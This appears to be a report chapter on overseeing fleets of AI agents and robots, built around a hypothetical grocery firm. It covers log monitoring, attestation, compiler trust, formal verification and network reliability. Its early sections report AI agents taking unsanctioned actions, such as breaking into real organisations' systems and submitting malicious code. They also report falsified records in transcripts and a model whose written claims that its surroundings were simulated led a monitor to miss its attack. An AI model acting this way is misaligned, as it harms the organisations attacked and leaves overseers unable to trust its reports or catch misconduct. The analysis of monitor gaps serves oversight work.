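People acted quickly once there was a warning, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days. The warning also depended on one agent using Tor. If it had used an ordinary connection, the traffic might have looked normal. The project's human maintainer rejected the malicious code without help from the institute.

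AISI's rate and Anthropic's are not comparable, mainly because the two organisations counted different things. AISI counted unsanctioned actions, including failed attempts, and found ten in 122, or about 8%. Anthropic counted runs in which a model actually got into a real organisation's systems, and found six in 141,006, or about 0.004%. The first rate is some 1,900 times the second, but very few or none of AISI's ten might meet Anthropic's definition, and Anthropic's six might grow if it counted what AISI did.

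The runs also differed. AISI's 122 came from a single difficult exercise, and some of its instructions wrongly implied that the agent could not succeed within the rules. Anthropic's 141,006 covered many tests, models and dates. BTW Media warns that this larger number describes the scope of a review, and that a failure rate calculated from it would be falsely precise. AISI could also check 122 runs far more thoroughly than anyone could check 141,006, so Anthropic probably missed a larger share of any failures in its runs.

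A measured rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on the test. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs at AISI. In September, Anthropic reported that the model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of a simulated exercise. That exercise could be solved only by going out of bounds, and another AI system was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure can be used to predict how the model would behave when ordering Fernhill's lettuce.

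### Models that read logs

AI developers use models to read agent transcripts because there are millions of them, too many for any company to hire people to read. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which a monitor model reads what an agent did and flags anything suspicious, and a human reviewer decides whether it is serious. This monitoring is *offline*, meaning it happens after the agent has acted, so it can alert the owner that an agent deleted a database but can't prevent the deletion.

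GovAI, a research organisation, argues that companies publish too little for outsiders to judge how well their monitoring works. Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors on invented transcripts of bad behaviour. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these transcripts, but later filters may discard some of them, and it does not report how many reach a human. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

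Without the missing figures, a detection rate could greatly overstate the share of bad cases that people act on. Suppose a company monitors 99% of its agents' work, the monitor flags 90% of the bad cases it sees, later filters pass 80% of those flags to reviewers, and reviewers take 90% of them seriously. The company could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate, but people would act on only 64% of the bad cases. GovAI wants companies to publish figures for each of these stages, along with how long it takes to detect an attack.

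The unmonitored share may also be riskier than its size suggests. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents leaves out less than 0.1% of traffic, which could still be thousands of sessions out of ten million. The gaps are mainly in custom and local set-ups, where an agent may be doing something unusual.

Reading every log is expensive. OpenAI accepted a 20% increase in computing for its new safety monitoring, according to The Next Web. An owner could save money by having a cheap program search for warning signs and a costlier model read only what the program flags, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts. But anything the cheap program misses never reaches the costlier model.

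An agent's written reasoning can also mislead the monitor watching it. In its September assessment, Anthropic tested whether one of its offline monitors would have caught the July incidents. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8 with instructions to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour, followed by a second filter. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack, but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the attack as harmless. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of its actions.

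Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not always help. The monitor flagged the research model's run only because the model had written that it had caused harm. An owner could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either check raised a flag. That would roughly double the cost and cause more false alarms.

The excuses the monitor read may explain its failure better than any blind spots shared by the two Claude models. In another of Anthropic's experiments, separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at the results of single actions from the incident, without the story that led up to them, and were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. A monitor from a different company might therefore well have accepted the excuses too.

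A second monitor helps less if it shares the first one's blind spots. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad runs and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 1%. If the second is a copy of the first with the same instructions, both may miss the same 10%, and the owner would be paying for a second monitor that catches no additional bad runs. The 81% in the table above also assumed independent mistakes.

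A transcript is good evidence of what an agent did but weaker evidence of why it did it. Anthropic had been persuaded in much the same way as its monitor. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, because Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. It withdrew that description in September. It now thinks that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

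Since the three incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic has added real-time monitors. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitors block the action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic found that they reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in those incidents. That is encouraging, but Anthropic built the monitors with those incidents in mind, so the result is only weak evidence that they would catch other kinds of misbehaviour.

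A monitor also needs a description of what the agent is allowed to do. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes in its summary of the technical report that AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. A monitor with the same instructions would have had no clear rule to apply. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write down which targets and actions are in scope, and to give that description to both the agent and the monitor.

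### The privacy cost of recording everything

The logs used to detect an agent's misbehaviour also contain personal information about other people. Fernhill's office agents answer complaints, so their transcripts include customers' addresses, allergies and arguments about refunds. In standard internal coding set-ups, OpenAI's monitor has access to the whole conversation, including the employee's messages and the model's reasoning. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI argues that privacy is protected because people see only the conversations that look problematic.

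This is better for privacy than having people read everything, but it still exposes private information. Each false alarm lets a stranger read an innocent conversation, and the imaginary monitor above would raise 141 false alarms to find five or six bad runs. The full collection also still exists, and a thief or a court could obtain it. When an agent breaks into another company, the agent's transcript may contain that company's secrets too. Anthropic published a redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run but held back others to protect the organisations affected.

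Deleting logs quickly protects people, but it would have hidden the January incident for good. An owner can reduce this conflict by keeping different records for different lengths of time. The first pass of Anthropic's large search needed only signs such as web addresses, not whole conversations. Fernhill could delete conversations after a month but keep a year of records showing which addresses its agents contacted and what payments they made. It could then discover in August that an agent had contacted a stranger's server in January, though it would probably never learn why.

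## Verifying what a program is and what it will do

Fernhill's robots write their own logs, so a robot with the wrong software may also keep a misleading log. Some OpenAI transcripts contained falsified records. An owner therefore has to know which program a machine is running before relying on its log. Knowing which program is running does not establish how it will behave, because a robot running version 9, the approved software, may still drive into a canal.

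### Attestation

An altered program can claim to be version 9, so Fernhill gains little by asking it. *Attestation* gives the job to a part of the device that ordinary software can't change, usually a security chip or a protected area of the processor. *TRACES* (2024) sets out the usual exchange in four steps, with Fernhill's server here as the one checking:

1. The server sends the robot a *challenge*, such as a random number it has never used before.
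2. The protected part of the robot computes a *measurement* of the robot's software, and signs the measurement and the challenge together with a secret key.
3. The robot sends the signed report to the server.
4. The server checks the report against the value it expects for version 9.

The measurement is a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the program changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash, nobody knows how to make a different program with the same fingerprint. The signature shows that the report came from the protected part, since the robot's other software can't read the key. The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise, a robot could save a good report on Monday and send it again on Tuesday, after someone had altered its software. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) calls this a replay attack.

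A computer usually starts in stages, and each stage can measure the next before handing over to it. The security chip combines the measurements into one running value:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement).

Software can add to this value but can't set it back without restarting the machine. A malicious program that loads third therefore can't erase the evidence that it loaded, because the second stage has already measured it.

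Some early methods used no secret key and relied partly on how quickly a device answered, according to *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024). These methods work badly over a wireless connection with unpredictable delays. Later designs added a key, but doing everything in special hardware is too expensive for the cheapest devices. Hybrid designs store the key in hardware and use a small piece of trusted software to do the measuring, and they might suit Fernhill's refrigerators.

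The owner also has to keep the expected values up to date. If Fernhill has three robot models, each with four approved versions of the software, it needs twelve values. A robot running an approved software repair will fail the check until someone adds the repaired version's value.

### Checking thousands of devices

Checking 6,000 robots one after another, at a second each, would take 100 minutes. *Swarm attestation* splits this work among the devices. SEDA, the first such scheme according to *ERASMUS* (2017), arranges them in a tree, where each device checks those below it and passes one combined report upwards. If every robot checks two others, 6,000 robots fit into a tree with 13 levels, and the check takes less than half a minute.

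Combining reports can lose detail. *ERASMUS* describes a range of possible results, from a single yes or no for the whole group to the state of each device. Fernhill would learn from a single "no" that at least one of its 6,000 robots had the wrong software, but not which ones.

Delivery robots also move around, but the early schemes SEDA, SANA and LISA need the network to stay almost still during a check. In *ERASMUS*, devices avoid this problem by measuring themselves on a schedule, so the owner can collect the results later. *PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) combines self-measurement with minimum consensus, in which neighbours repeatedly compare values and keep the lowest until they all agree. It worked efficiently in realistic simulations of large, changing networks.

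An owner can save more effort by checking some devices less often. *WISE* (2018) starts by checking every device, then concentrates on those most likely to be compromised. This saves battery power, but an attacker who understood the system would choose a device with no history of compromise.

### What a valid report leaves open

A measurement describes a device at one moment. *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022) describes VRASED, a formally verified attestation design for cheap devices. The proof guarantees that the report matches a snapshot of the device's memory and that nothing altered the memory during the measurement. Someone could still change the software a second later. A compromised device might also stall after receiving the server's challenge to gain time for such a change, so the server in *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) treats a late answer as a warning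 sign. However, a delivery robot may answer late only because it lost its connection in a tunnel.

An attacker can make a program carry out its own instructions in the wrong order without changing the program, so the measurement will still match. Designs such as *TRACES* therefore audit a device while it runs.

Whether an owner can trust a robot's reports also depends on the hardware. Anyone who gets the secret key out of a robot's chip can sign false reports in that robot's name, and a flaw in the chip's design might expose every robot that uses that chip.

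Attestation gives Fernhill no information about the sixty robots that don't respond. Fernhill could bar a silent robot from making deliveries until it passes a check, which is a sensible rule for a machine that may have been stolen. But if 59 of the sixty merely have flat batteries or no signal, Fernhill will have to deal with 59 false alarms to catch one bad robot. Taking a chip apart takes time, so a robot that has been silent for a day deserves more suspicion than one that missed a single check.

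### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Passing every check shows only that a robot is running the file that the manufacturer released. People usually review a program's *source code*, the text that programmers write. A program called a *compiler* translates this text into the machine code that the robot runs. Ken Thompson argued in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that reading the source code can't show that a program is trustworthy if the compiler is corrupt.

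Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can include any amount of extra material and reproduce that too. He then pointed out that a compiler can pass on information that its source no longer contains. Programmers have to specify only once, in the compiler's source, which number stands for a special character. After that, they can write the character's symbol instead, and the compiler will supply the number when it compiles its own next version.

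Thompson combined these ideas in a corrupt compiler. When it compiled the Unix login program, it would add a secret password that let Thompson in. It would also recognise when it was compiling a new compiler and add both alterations to the result. After compiling the corrupt compiler once, Thompson could delete the alterations from its source. Anyone who then read the source of the login program and the compiler would find nothing wrong, yet every new compiler built this way would still contain both alterations. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

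Thompson actually built the compiler, though he never released it publicly. According to David A. Wheeler's page on *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made it grow by one byte each time it recompiled itself. Its users noticed and tinkered with it until the self-copying stopped working, though Thompson wasn't sure they ever realised what was going on. Criminals have used a simpler version of the idea. The security company FireEye estimated that in 2015, developers who had installed a tainted copy of Apple's programming tools unknowingly put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps.

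Wheeler's reply, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, was to use a second compiler to check the first. He developed the method from an idea of Henry Spencer's. In the simplest case, *A* is a suspect compiler that normally compiles itself, *s* is its source code, and *T* is an independent compiler:

1. Compile *s* with *T*. Call the result *B*.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*. Call the result *A′*.
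3. Compare *A′* with *A*, bit by bit.

*A* and *B* will normally contain different machine code, because compilers translate source code differently. But if *A* is unaltered, both were made from the same source and do the same job, so they should produce identical files when they compile *s*. If *A* has Thompson's alteration, *A′* won't have it, and the files will differ. The method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Most compilers do this or can be made to.

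The compiler *T* can have flaws and even hidden malicious code, as long as no hidden code affects this test. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose *T* after the attack or write a new one. Wheeler formally proved that the method works and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had corrupted on purpose.

A match shows that the source accurately describes the compiler, which makes reading the source worthwhile again. It doesn't show that the source is harmless. In 2016, people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-tracking calls to the programs it compiled, and Wheeler says his method wouldn't typically detect that. The second compiler must also be independent. Developers of the GNU Mes compiler got identical files on three different operating systems, but Wheeler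 thinks this added only limited confidence, because all three used versions of GCC and shared many components. Corrupt hardware is a harder problem because chips are much more difficult to compare than files.

Thompson was right that reading source code isn't enough by itself. But Wheeler's method lets people check a compiler somebody else wrote, so Thompson's conclusion that they can trust only code they wrote themselves is too strong.

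### What no checker can decide

Suppose Fernhill has confirmed that its robots run version 9 and that the source is accurate, and now wants a tool that reads any program and decides whether it will misbehave. *Rice's theorem*, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a perfect tool of this kind. The theorem applies to any property of what a program computes, not how its text looks. If some programs have the property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

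A perfect checker for the property "never orders lettuce" could also be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes. Someone could take a program that places no orders and add a final line that orders lettuce. The new program would order lettuce only if the original program finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

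Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gave a similar proof about viruses, which he defined as programs that put copies of themselves, possibly altered, into other programs. If a perfect virus detector existed, someone could write a program that ran the detector on itself and infected other programs only if the detector classified it as not a virus. The program would then be a virus exactly when the detector classified it as not a virus. The detector would be wrong either way, so no perfect detector can exist.

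These proofs rule out a checker that handles every program, always gives an answer and never makes a mistake, but they allow one that sometimes answers "don't know" or rejects some harmless programs. Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus, someone can write a detector that catches it, although for any particular detector, someone can also write a virus that evades it. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that people should look for solutions that work well in practice.

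The theorems concern idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real robot has a finite number of possible states, so checking them all is possible in theory, but not in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states.

### Programs built to be proved

An owner can choose which programs to run, so they don't need a method that works for every program. Fernhill could admit only programs that come with a proof of good behaviour, an approach called *formal verification*. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a simple program can check a finished one.

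For example, suppose all of Fernhill's purchasing agents have to send their orders through a small program, the gateway, which has a daily limit of $10,000. The gateway keeps a running total, *s*, which starts the day at 0. When an agent requests *r* dollars, the gateway pays only if *r* is positive and *s* + *r* is at most 10,000, and then adds *r* to *s*. The total starts within the limit, and no single request can take it over the limit, so no series of requests can either, however long.

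The proof rests on an unstated assumption that the gateway handles one request at a time. Suppose the gateway has already spent $9,000, and two agents each ask for $1,000 at the same moment. If it checks both requests before updating the total, it will approve both, bringing the total to $11,000. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to Fernhill's gateway.

The best-known large example is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is a very small kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes a proof that the C source code meets the kernel's *specification*, a precise mathematical description of what it must do. A separate proof shows that the machine code means the same as the source, so nobody has to trust the compiler, which is another answer to Thompson. Other proofs show that the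 kernel can stop programs from reading or altering each other's data without permission. The proofs also rule out common kinds of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as documented and that the boot code is correct. They apply only when seL4 runs on a single processor core, and they don't cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations. They also depend on the specification matching what its writers intended, since formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", as Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* puts it.

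Faults fixed in seL4 in 2026 showed how much these boundaries matter. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 22 July, lists fixes for several faults found while extending the proofs to a new configuration. The next release fixed more faults, all in unverified configurations or in code outside the scope of the proofs. Anthropic had reported a number of them, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The location of the faults, outside what had been proved, is good but limited evidence for the proofs.

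### What AI-written proofs have changed

Most software remains unverified because proofs take so much work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, says the proof of the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. Each line of code took half a person-day and 23 lines of proof. Heiser gives 11 person-years, but he counts only the main proof, not the tools that later projects could reuse. The effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's length, so a kernel with a specification twice as long might take four times the work.

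In 2026, AI has sharply reduced the work of proving software correct. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set taken from seL4. An earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077, or 8%. Experts who worked with the new system spent 71% less effort writing proofs on average.

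By autumn, AI was writing whole proofs of systems that people use. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. AI agents wrote the proofs, which run to about 1.6 million lines, and the project took 102 days. Even if both researchers worked every day, that is about 15 minutes of work per line of code, compared with half a day for seL4. AI doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two are experts and could use proof methods that didn't exist in 2009. But xv6 also runs on several processor cores at once, which seL4's proofs don't yet cover. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

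Smaller programs now cost very little to verify. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 prove that solutions to 1,007 programming-competition problems were correct. The model proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The benchmark's original test, published in May, used a different proof tool, and the best model succeeded on only 14% of problems at the first attempt. The newer model seems to explain much of the improvement, since Opus 5.5 also did well with the original tool, failing on only one of the 50 problems with the longest proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that cryptographic code, which is harder to verify, costs a few dollars per line.

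An owner can accept these proofs without trusting the AI that wrote them. In the test by Serbanuta and colleagues, the agents could fill in a proof but couldn't change the program or the theorem, and a separate checker examined every step. For the same reason, Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't read their 1.6 million lines of proof.

However, somebody still has to check that the theorem states the right thing. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents moved a verified C compiler from one proof language to another in six weeks. It warns that the checker can accept a valid proof of a wrongly translated statement. Deciding what to prove may now be harder than proving it. In the benchmark's original test, the best model wrote correct code for 92% of problems, but a correct specification for only 48% on the first attempt. Newer models probably write better specifications, but no checker can confirm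 that a specification describes what the owner wants.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed errors. A computer that did nothing would also satisfy this theorem, so they ran the system to confirm that it produces output. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another.

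### Why a learned model is harder

An AI company can compute a fingerprint of a model's weights, and the server running the model can attest to it. If the fingerprint matches, the owner knows which model is running and that nobody has replaced or retrained it. With seL4, a match would let the owner predict a good deal, because the proofs describe the behaviour of a particular file and attestation could show that a device is running that file. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, so the fingerprint identifies the model but doesn't show what it will do in a new situation.

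The weights are also only part of an agent. Fernhill's purchasing agent consists of a model, its instructions, its tools and any safety filters around it. When the UK AI Security Institute turned off the developers' filters for its tests, the models' weights stayed the same. A fuller attestation could measure the instructions and filters too, but not the emails the agent will read tomorrow, any of which might change what it does. If Fernhill rents the model from an AI company, it can't measure anything itself and has to rely on the company's attestation.

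Wheeler's method doesn't carry over well either. It works because people can read a compiler's source code and learn what the compiler does. A model's nearest equivalent to source code is its training data and the program that trained it. Even if a company repeated the training and got exactly the same weights, it would confirm only where the model came from, because nobody can read the training data and work out how the model will answer a supplier.

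The main obstacle here is the number of texts a model could receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 pieces. No one can test more than a tiny fraction of them, so a proof would have to cover huge numbers of texts at once. Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle, because a model always finishes computing its next word and the number of possible texts of a given length is finite.

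Researchers can prove how a small neural network will behave by working with ranges of inputs. For example, if a single unit computes 3*a* − 2*b* + 1, where *a* is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the result must be between 2.5 and 3.5. If a robot brakes whenever the result is above 2, this proves that it will brake for every input in those ranges.

Errors build up from layer to layer. Suppose a later unit subtracts this result from itself. The answer is always zero, but a method that tracks only the range 2.5 to 3.5 gives a range of −1 to 1. After many layers, the ranges may be too wide to prove anything useful. More precise methods exist, but they need far more computing as networks grow.

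Even a perfect verification method would need a specification. "Brake when the result is above 2" is easy to write down, but nobody knows how to express "buy sensibly" or "don't deceive the manager" as exact conditions on a model's input and output text. Owners therefore have to judge the model itself by tests, and Mythos 5's results varied widely across tests.

The most useful proofs of 2026 for an owner of agents are about the code that a model writes and the software around it. Fernhill could let an agent write a delivery program and refuse to install it until a checker had accepted a proof. It could also confine the agent with software proved correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved such a result for xv6's *sandbox*, which restricts what a program can do. An unverified program in the sandbox can print anything on the screen until the next restart, but it can't corrupt the kernel or modify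 any files except those already open to it when it starts. The proof makes no assumptions about what the program is, so in principle it would also cover an AI agent, though an agent with internet access can do harm that a theorem about files doesn't cover.

Where proof is impractical, software can check a program's behaviour as it runs. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes a tool that generates checks that each part of a system, and the system as a whole, follows its specification. At the same conference, Anjana Rajan warned that every part of a system can behave exactly as proven while the whole remains unpredictable.

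Fernhill's gateway has the same strength and weakness. Its proof doesn't depend on how the agents behave, so it holds even if all 500 are careless or malicious, provided that they have no other way to spend money. But the proof covers only the $10,000 daily limit, not what the agents buy, so they could spend the full amount on lettuce.

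## Sending orders and receiving reports across an unreliable network

Fernhill's manager sees the robots only through their messages, and every message describes the past. If a robot reports its position every 30 seconds and moves at 1.5 metres a second, its dot on the map can be 45 metres from its actual position, even without network delay. Reports may also arrive in the wrong order. If a robot sends "stuck" and then "moving again", it will look stuck if the second message arrives before the first. Numbering each robot's reports solves this, because the dashboard can ignore an old report that arrives late. But the numbers don't show whether robot 12 got stuck before robot 40, and timestamps may not either, because the robots' clocks may not match.

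### A consistent picture of three machines

Late reports cause more trouble when machines affect each other. Suppose three purchasing agents share a budget of $10,000 and send each other money when one runs short. A has $5,000, B has $3,000 and C has $2,000. The manager asks A for its balance, and A reports $5,000. A then sends $1,000 to B. When the manager asks B and C, they report $4,000 and $2,000. The reports add up to $11,000 because the manager counted $1,000 twice, even though every agent reported its balance correctly.

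Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, showed how to avoid this without stopping the agents or giving them a common clock. Their method uses a special message, a *marker*, to separate the transfers made before an agent recorded its balance from those made afterwards:

1. One agent starts by recording its own balance. It sends a marker to each of the others before it sends them anything else.
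2. When an agent receives its first marker, it records its own balance and sends markers to the others in the same way.
3. After recording its balance, each agent also notes any money that arrives from another agent before that agent's marker does. This money was in transit.
4. The snapshot is complete when every agent has received a marker from each of the others.

Suppose A starts, and sends B $1,000 just after sending the markers. C hasn't received a marker yet, and sends A $500.

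| Agent | What happens | What the snapshot records |
|---|---|---|
| A | Records its balance, then receives $500 from C before C's marker | $5,000, plus $500 in transit |
| B | Receives A's marker, then A's $1,000 | $3,000 |
| C | Sends $500, then receives A's marker | $1,500 |
| Total | | $10,000 |

The total is now correct, but the snapshot shows a situation that never existed. A had already sent its $1,000 when C sent the $500, so A never had $5,000 while C had $1,500. Chandy and Lamport proved that the agents could have passed through the recorded situation between the real one when the snapshot began and the real one when it ended, with each agent's own events in the same order.

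This is enough to detect a *stable property*, a condition that lasts once it begins. One example is deadlock, where agent A waits for B, B for C and C for A. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, the agents are still deadlocked when the snapshot finishes. If it shows none, there was none when the snapshot began, but one may have formed since. A robot blocking a ramp may move at any moment, so a snapshot can't establish that the ramp is blocked now.

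The method also assumes that every message arrives, and in the order it was sent. If one agent is switched off, the others wait for its marker forever. Fernhill would have to leave out its sixty silent robots and accept a picture of the other 5,940.

### The two generals

Orders raise a different problem if the network can lose messages. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a puzzle that the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

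General A proposes an attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that General B received the message. B sends an acknowledgement, but won't attack without knowing that it arrived. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

No number of acknowledgements can guarantee that the generals attack together. Suppose some plan did work, and that it used the fewest delivered messages of any working plan. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the plan ensures that the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it used the fewest. A plan with no messages can't work either, because B would never hear about the attack. The argument holds even if every messenger happens to get through.

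At Fernhill, the manager orders a robot to change its route, and the robot confirms. The manager then knows that the robot has accepted the order, but the robot has no evidence that its confirmation arrived. The manager could acknowledge the confirmation, but wouldn't know whether the robot had received the acknowledgement. Halpern and Moses use the term *common knowledge* for a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels of knowledge.

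Most orders don't need common knowledge. If the robot can safely change its route whenever the order arrives, the manager needs only one confirmation. Common knowledge matters when a half-completed change is worse than none. Suppose Fernhill wants to replace a robot's password. If either the robot or the server switches first, the robot is locked out. The easy solution is for the server to accept both passwords for a week, so the two sides don't have to switch at the same time.

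### Orders that survive a bad connection

The simplest remedy for lost messages is to repeat them. Suppose an order and its confirmation both get through 90% of the time. About 600 of Fernhill's 6,000 robots will not have confirmed after one attempt, about 60 after two, and about six after three. These estimates hold only if each attempt is independent, but a robot in an underground garage will miss every attempt.

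When no confirmation arrives, the manager can't tell whether the order or the confirmation was lost, so resending the order may cause it to be carried out twice. This is dangerous for some orders. If "buy 100 crates" arrives twice, Fernhill gets 200 crates. Programmers call an order *idempotent* if carrying it out twice has the same effect as doing so once. "Go to the depot" is idempotent, unlike "go forward ten metres". Fernhill can make the purchase safe to repeat by numbering the order, so that the supplier ignores a second copy with the same number.

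Orders also need time limits. An order sent on Monday to avoid Fifth Street could sit in a queue and reach a robot on Wednesday, after the street has reopened. Each order can carry an expiry time. It can also carry a version number, so that the robot rejects any order older than the last one it accepted.

The manager also needs a time limit for replies, but any limit is a guess, because a slow robot and a broken one look the same from the office. If Fernhill gives up after one minute, it may send a second robot with groceries that the first is about to deliver. If it waits an hour and the robot has broken down, the ice cream in the order will melt.

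### What a machine should do when cut off

Fernhill has to decide in advance what a robot should do without a connection, because it can't send instructions once the connection is lost. If the robot continues, it can still deliver the groceries, but it will also carry on with any mistake or outdated order. Pausing prevents new actions but may leave the robot somewhere dangerous, such as on a tram line. Returning to a safe place is often better than either, if the robot can get there without help. A lease, which is a permission to run that expires unless the owner renews it, makes stopping the default. Programs that replace their own lost copies, such as the Xerox worm, need special care because a broken link can split them in two, and each half may start replacing the copies it can no longer reach.

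Stopping caused problems for Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A power cut knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo had about 1,000 taxis in the city. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. A late reply holds up a waiting car just as a lost one would. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog and delayed some replies.

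Many robotaxis stopped at junctions, and some blocked others. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo ordered the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Tow truck operators said they spent hours removing cars.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and request remote help when they can't determine what to do. He blamed an "operational management failure", not the cars' software. Stopping is sensible for a single car, but when the same event stops hundreds, the staff can't answer every request and the stopped cars become a hazard. Axios points out that they could block emergency crews after an earthquake or a fire.

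Waymo responded with a software update to make its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce blocked junctions, but a car may also cross when a person would have told it to wait.

### Updates as mass orders

A software update is an order to many machines to change how they behave. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent one that crashed millions of computers. Its Falcon sensor, which looks for attacks, runs inside the Windows kernel, where an error can stop the whole machine. Between full updates, CrowdStrike sends the sensors small files that describe new signs of attack.

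CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced in February 2024, when the company added a new type of description with 21 fields but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. At first this did no harm, because every file had a wildcard in the last field, which matches any value, so the sensor never read a 21st. One of the descriptions released on 19 July required a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

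Several checks had missed the mismatch. The program that checked each file was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the last field. The new type had also passed a stress test, and the first few files had worked on customers' machines. None of these tests or files used the 21st value, so they could not reveal the mismatch.

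CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). Withdrawing it protected machines that had not yet received it, but a machine that kept crashing could not download the correction. The faulty order had in effect cut the command channel, so staff had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the disruption was far greater than that share suggests because many of them ran critical services. By 29 July, the number of sensors online had returned to about 99% of its level before the update.

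CrowdStrike has since adopted *staged release* for these files. A new file goes to a small test group, the *canary*, and then to larger and larger groups, or *rings*. After each step, the company waits and checks reports from the machines before going further. It can withdraw the file if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files.

This fault crashed machines soon after they received the file, so a canary would almost certainly have caught it. Catching rarer faults requires larger test groups. If an update breaks one robot in 100, a test on ten robots has a 10% chance of including a broken one, and a test on 100 has a 63% chance. Fernhill must also treat a robot that goes silent after an update as a possible failure.

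If an update protects against an attack already under way and Fernhill takes three days to go through the rings, some robots will remain vulnerable for three days. CrowdStrike had classed the July file as configuration data, not code, but it still crashed the machines. Fernhill should therefore treat a change to the written instructions of its 500 purchasing agents as an update, even if nobody has changed any code.

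### When an intruder controls the updates

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that no attacker could have exploited the faulty file. An attacker who controls an owner's update system doesn't need an exploitable bug, because the machines will install whatever that system sends.

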